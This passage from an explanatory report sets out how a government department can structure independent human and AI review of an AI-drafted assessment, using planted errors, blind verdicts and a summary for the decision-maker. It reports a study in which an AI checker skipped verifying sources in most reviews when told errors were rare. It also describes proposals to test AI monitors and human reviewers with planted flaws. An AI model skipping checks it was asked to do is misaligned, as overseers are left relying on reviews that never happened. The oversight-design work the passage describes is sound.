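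| Thursday | Reviewers see each other's objections and the AI checker's results, then settle disputes or send them to an arbiter | The arbiter doesn't see who objected or how senior they are | Mostly inference |
| Friday | The coordinator has the draft corrected, and reviewers check every change | Nothing | Sound in principle but largely untested |
| Next Monday | The department head receives a summary and decides | Nothing, though the individual files are available on request | Untested |

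The software should hide reviewers' verdicts from one another, because nurses rarely checked independently when only a policy told them to. It should also keep the locked verdicts after reviewers see each other's.

The AI checker can look up far more citations than the analyst, but its approval shouldn't replace a human check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the combined reviews of different AI models found only 56.7% of the errors planted in a set of documents and code. People and AI may notice different problems, though. In a survey about AI reviews at a large AI conference, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions rather than counts of errors,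 but they are a reason to give the AI its own task alongside the human reviewers.

The coordinator should also require the AI checker to open every source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had an AI model review drafts of company briefs and told it how often such drafts were wrong. When the stated error rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. Yet in one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. The model seems to have used the numbers in its prompt to weigh checking against the consequences of an error, and decided that checking wasn't worthwhile. An instruction to check "where necessary" could also lead a checker to skip sources.

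On Thursday, reviewers can settle most factual disputes by opening the source together. For disputes about judgement, a deputy secretary appoints an arbiter who has the right expertise and has not yet taken a position. The arbiter receives the disputed passage, the arguments and the evidence. The coordinator also sends the arbiter a random sample of passages that nobody disputed, since unanimous reviewers can be wrong. If the lawyer still believes after arbitration that part of the assessment is unlawful, the department head receives that objection in the lawyer's own words.

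Corrections need their own check because an AI asked to fix one paragraph may alter another. Software can compare the new version with version 1 and list every difference, including any that nobody requested. Each changed passage then goes back to the reviewer responsible for it, and to anyone whose section depends on it.

An approval should apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw. A commentary in GovInsider, *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, points out that a good review gives no protection if the organisation then sends out a different version. The software should therefore cancel the approval of any changed passage until someone has rechecked it, and block publication of any file that doesn't match the signed version.

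### What the department head should see

The department head can't repeat the review in an hour. If 8 of the assessment's 200 main claims are wrong, a spot check of ten random claims has only about a one-in-three chance of including even one of them. The summary should show how thorough the review was and where doubts remain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Reviewers opened 160 of the 180 cited sources, and the other 20 are all in Annex C. The lawyer checked every statement of law. No engineer checked the boiler failure rates. |
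| Disagreements | Reviewers disputed nine passages. The sources settled seven and the arbiter settled one. The lawyer still objects to the start date on page 31. |
| Estimated remaining errors | Reviewers found 24 errors, and the department has corrected them. About 8 others probably remain, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. |
| Changes since the review | Version 2 differs from version 1 in 26 passages, and reviewers have rechecked all of them. |

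In response, the department head might read page 31, remove Annex C and ask an engineer to check the failure rates before deciding, which three sets of initials would not have prompted them to do.

Approval rates can also hold steady while reviews become less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed near 50%. A manager who saw only the approvals without comment would have noticed almost no change. However, some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, and automated reviewers were taking over some of the work.

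The estimate of remaining errors comes from errors that the coordinator plants in the reviewers' copies. Suppose the coordinator plants five in each assessment, and reviewers have found 75 of the 100 planted in the last 20 assessments. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 24 real errors they found this time are 75% of about 32, which leaves about 8 still to be found. With only 100 planted errors, the team's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 82%, which gives the range of 5 to 13.

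That range is too narrow if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers find only 60% of real errors, 16 remain. The department can compare the result with a capture-recapture estimate from the 12 shared pages, though that method also tends to underestimate the number of hard-to-find errors. Both methods estimate how many errors remain, not how harmful they are, so the summary should also list the claims that matter most to the decision and who checked each one.

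### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports use a similar test called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button when they notice a threat and immediately learns whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with nearly 50% higher odds for each additional standard deviation in their planted-image score.

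Officers found 79% of the real items, which were harder to find than the planted images. An officer who finds 90% of planted images may therefore find a smaller share of real threats. If planted errors in documents are also easier to find than real ones, the department will overestimate its reviewers' detection rate and underestimate how many errors remain.

The test also needs many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers. Decisions that affect an individual officer, such as compulsory retraining, required between 159 and 324 images to reach the recommended reliability, depending on the period. With five planted errors per assessment, a reviewer would need to complete about 20 assessments even for the rough comparison.

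A much smaller number of planted errors, such as five, can still reveal a reviewer who isn't checking the work. If a reviewer normally finds 80% of planted errors, and finding one doesn't change the odds of finding another, the chance of missing all five is about 1 in 3,000. But the same reviewer has only a 33% chance of finding all five, so missing one or two is very weak evidence of a problem.

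Planting errors may also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that appeared in only a small share of images. Students found more of these letters when the researchers added images with planted targets and gave feedback on them. In one experiment, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms didn't increase, contrary to the earlier expectation that artificial faults would make inspectors object more readily.

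When every planted target was the same letter, this benefit didn't extend to the other letter the students were looking for. A department that plants only false citations might therefore make its analyst better at finding them but not at finding wrong units or outdated prices. The coordinator should vary the kinds of planted errors and include some that reviewers have recently missed.

Planted errors must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 images with planted threats. The officers judged about a third of the images unrealistic, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat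 in a bag. Officers could learn to look for such flaws instead of threats. In a document, altering a genuine claim is probably safer than adding a new paragraph, because the new paragraph's style might stand out.

The coordinator must count false objections too. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing reviewers on both flawed and sound cases, then calculating the standard measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

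d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false objection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher percentages become positive. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors and objects to 5% of sound claims has a d′ of about 2.5. One who finds 90% but objects to 20% of sound claims has a d′ of about 2.1. The second reviewer finds more errors but is worse at telling sound claims from wrong ones.

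Gan and Gan also recommend testing people without their usual AI checker. In their mathematical illustration, an organisation with an excellent checker lets its staff's skills decline because they are rarely needed. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from a model with assumed costs, so they show a possible danger that has not been measured. For the boiler assessment, this danger would be a reason to have the analyst check some citations without the AI's help throughout the year.

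Running such a programme takes sustained effort. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that some airports had switched off planted images for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in 2013. Officers also seem to have known about some of the separate covert tests run by local staff, since they did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests. A small department would have the same difficulty if everyone knew which colleague planted the errors and when.

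The coordinator should plant errors only in the reviewers' copies and make corrections in a clean master copy, so that no planted error is published. This is easier in blind parallel review than in a sequence where one file passes from person to person. Reviewers should know that the department plants errors, but not where. The coordinator should identify the planted errors before Thursday's discussion so that nobody wastes time arguing about one.

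In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They note that researchers have tested automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They also propose sending deliberately flawed proposals to the officials who authorise major decisions and reporting how many the officials reject. They warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The department could test its head's summary page in the same way, by occasionally preparing one for a practice assessment that nobody should sign.

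### Passing on reasons without verdicts

There are good reasons to let reviewers see earlier work. If the analyst changes the cost of a boiler inspection from £60 to £85 without explanation, the lawyer may assume the new figure is a mistake. Blind reviewers also duplicate each other's findings. In the earlier example, where two reviewers each find 80 of 100 wrong claims, both report the same 64. If each report takes ten minutes to write, the duplicates take more than ten hours.

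Recorded reasons may matter more when an AI wrote the draft, because the person who prompted it may not know why the draft uses a particular figure. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed software reviewers and found that 70.9% said they asked for clarification when reviewing code written by a person, compared with 50.0% for code written by AI. The department should therefore record the AI's sources and assumptions during drafting, instead of relying on someone to reconstruct them afterwards.

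The coordinator can tell the next reviewer why something was changed without passing on an earlier reviewer's verdict. Before the lawyer starts, for example, the coordinator could pass on this note: "Page 22: inspection cost changed from £60 to £85. The 2026 price survey, table 4, gives £85. The draft had used the 2021 survey." The lawyer learns what changed and where to verify it, but not who made the change, how senior they are or whether they approved the rest of the page. A note reading "Costs checked and approved" would give the lawyer a verdict without any evidence to check.

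Each piece of evidence should also be linked clearly to the claim it concerns. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI models as auditors of compliance decisions, varying how much detail the models received about the steps behind each decision. The models caught nearly all errors when the contrary evidence was visible. But when the evidence had no labels linking it to the options under review, in about 60% of false alarms the model wrote that it could not tell which option the evidence concerned. People may respond differently, but a lawyer would probably also struggle with a folder of sources that nobody had matched to the text.

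Known faults are harder to pass on safely, because if the coordinator marks five faulty passages in the lawyer's copy, the lawyer may assume the unmarked text is sound. One solution is to correct obvious faults, such as broken tables and missing pages, before freezing version 1, and to hold back the other known faults until the lawyer has filed. Some faults will then be reported twice, but the lawyer's search will be independent. With separate duties, most of the duplication will be in the policy officer's general reading and the 12 shared pages.

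Sequential review with visible results remains the better choice when one check can't begin without the result of another. For example, a lawyer can't judge whether a fee is lawful until an analyst has worked out how much it will be. The analyst can pass on the amount and the calculation, and the lawyer can still form an independent view of the law.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to check identifications made by certain remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification unless they have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each reviewer must have the necessary competence, training and authority. *Article 14* allows an exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement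 is disproportionate under EU or national law.

This rule doesn't apply yet. The Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with exceptions, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July, changed some of the dates. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for this group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

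The wording leaves open whether the second person may know the first person's conclusion. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, the two people may come from the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An organisation could therefore argue that it complies when a colleague checks the operator's match after seeing the operator's approval. In the Brandon Mayfield case, a second examiner confirmed the false identification. Organisations that want the second check to be independent should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, whether or not the law requires it.

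Article 14(5) doesn't cover an AI-drafted assessment, and the official guidance on drafting is more general. The Australian Department of Finance tells its staff to review all AI outputs and make sure a human is responsible for the final decision. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* dates the guidance to March and April 2026. In the UK, Government Communications promises human oversight when staff produce and review fixed content such as press releases, posters and direct mail. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that the government had given civil servants guidance and training on using generative AI.

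An instruction to review every output doesn't specify who should check what or whether reviewers should see each other's verdicts, and it is easy to satisfy on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the EU's oversight rules, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A department could pass a checklist by producing three signatures for the boiler assessment, but its reviewers would have to find planted errors to pass an experiment that used them.
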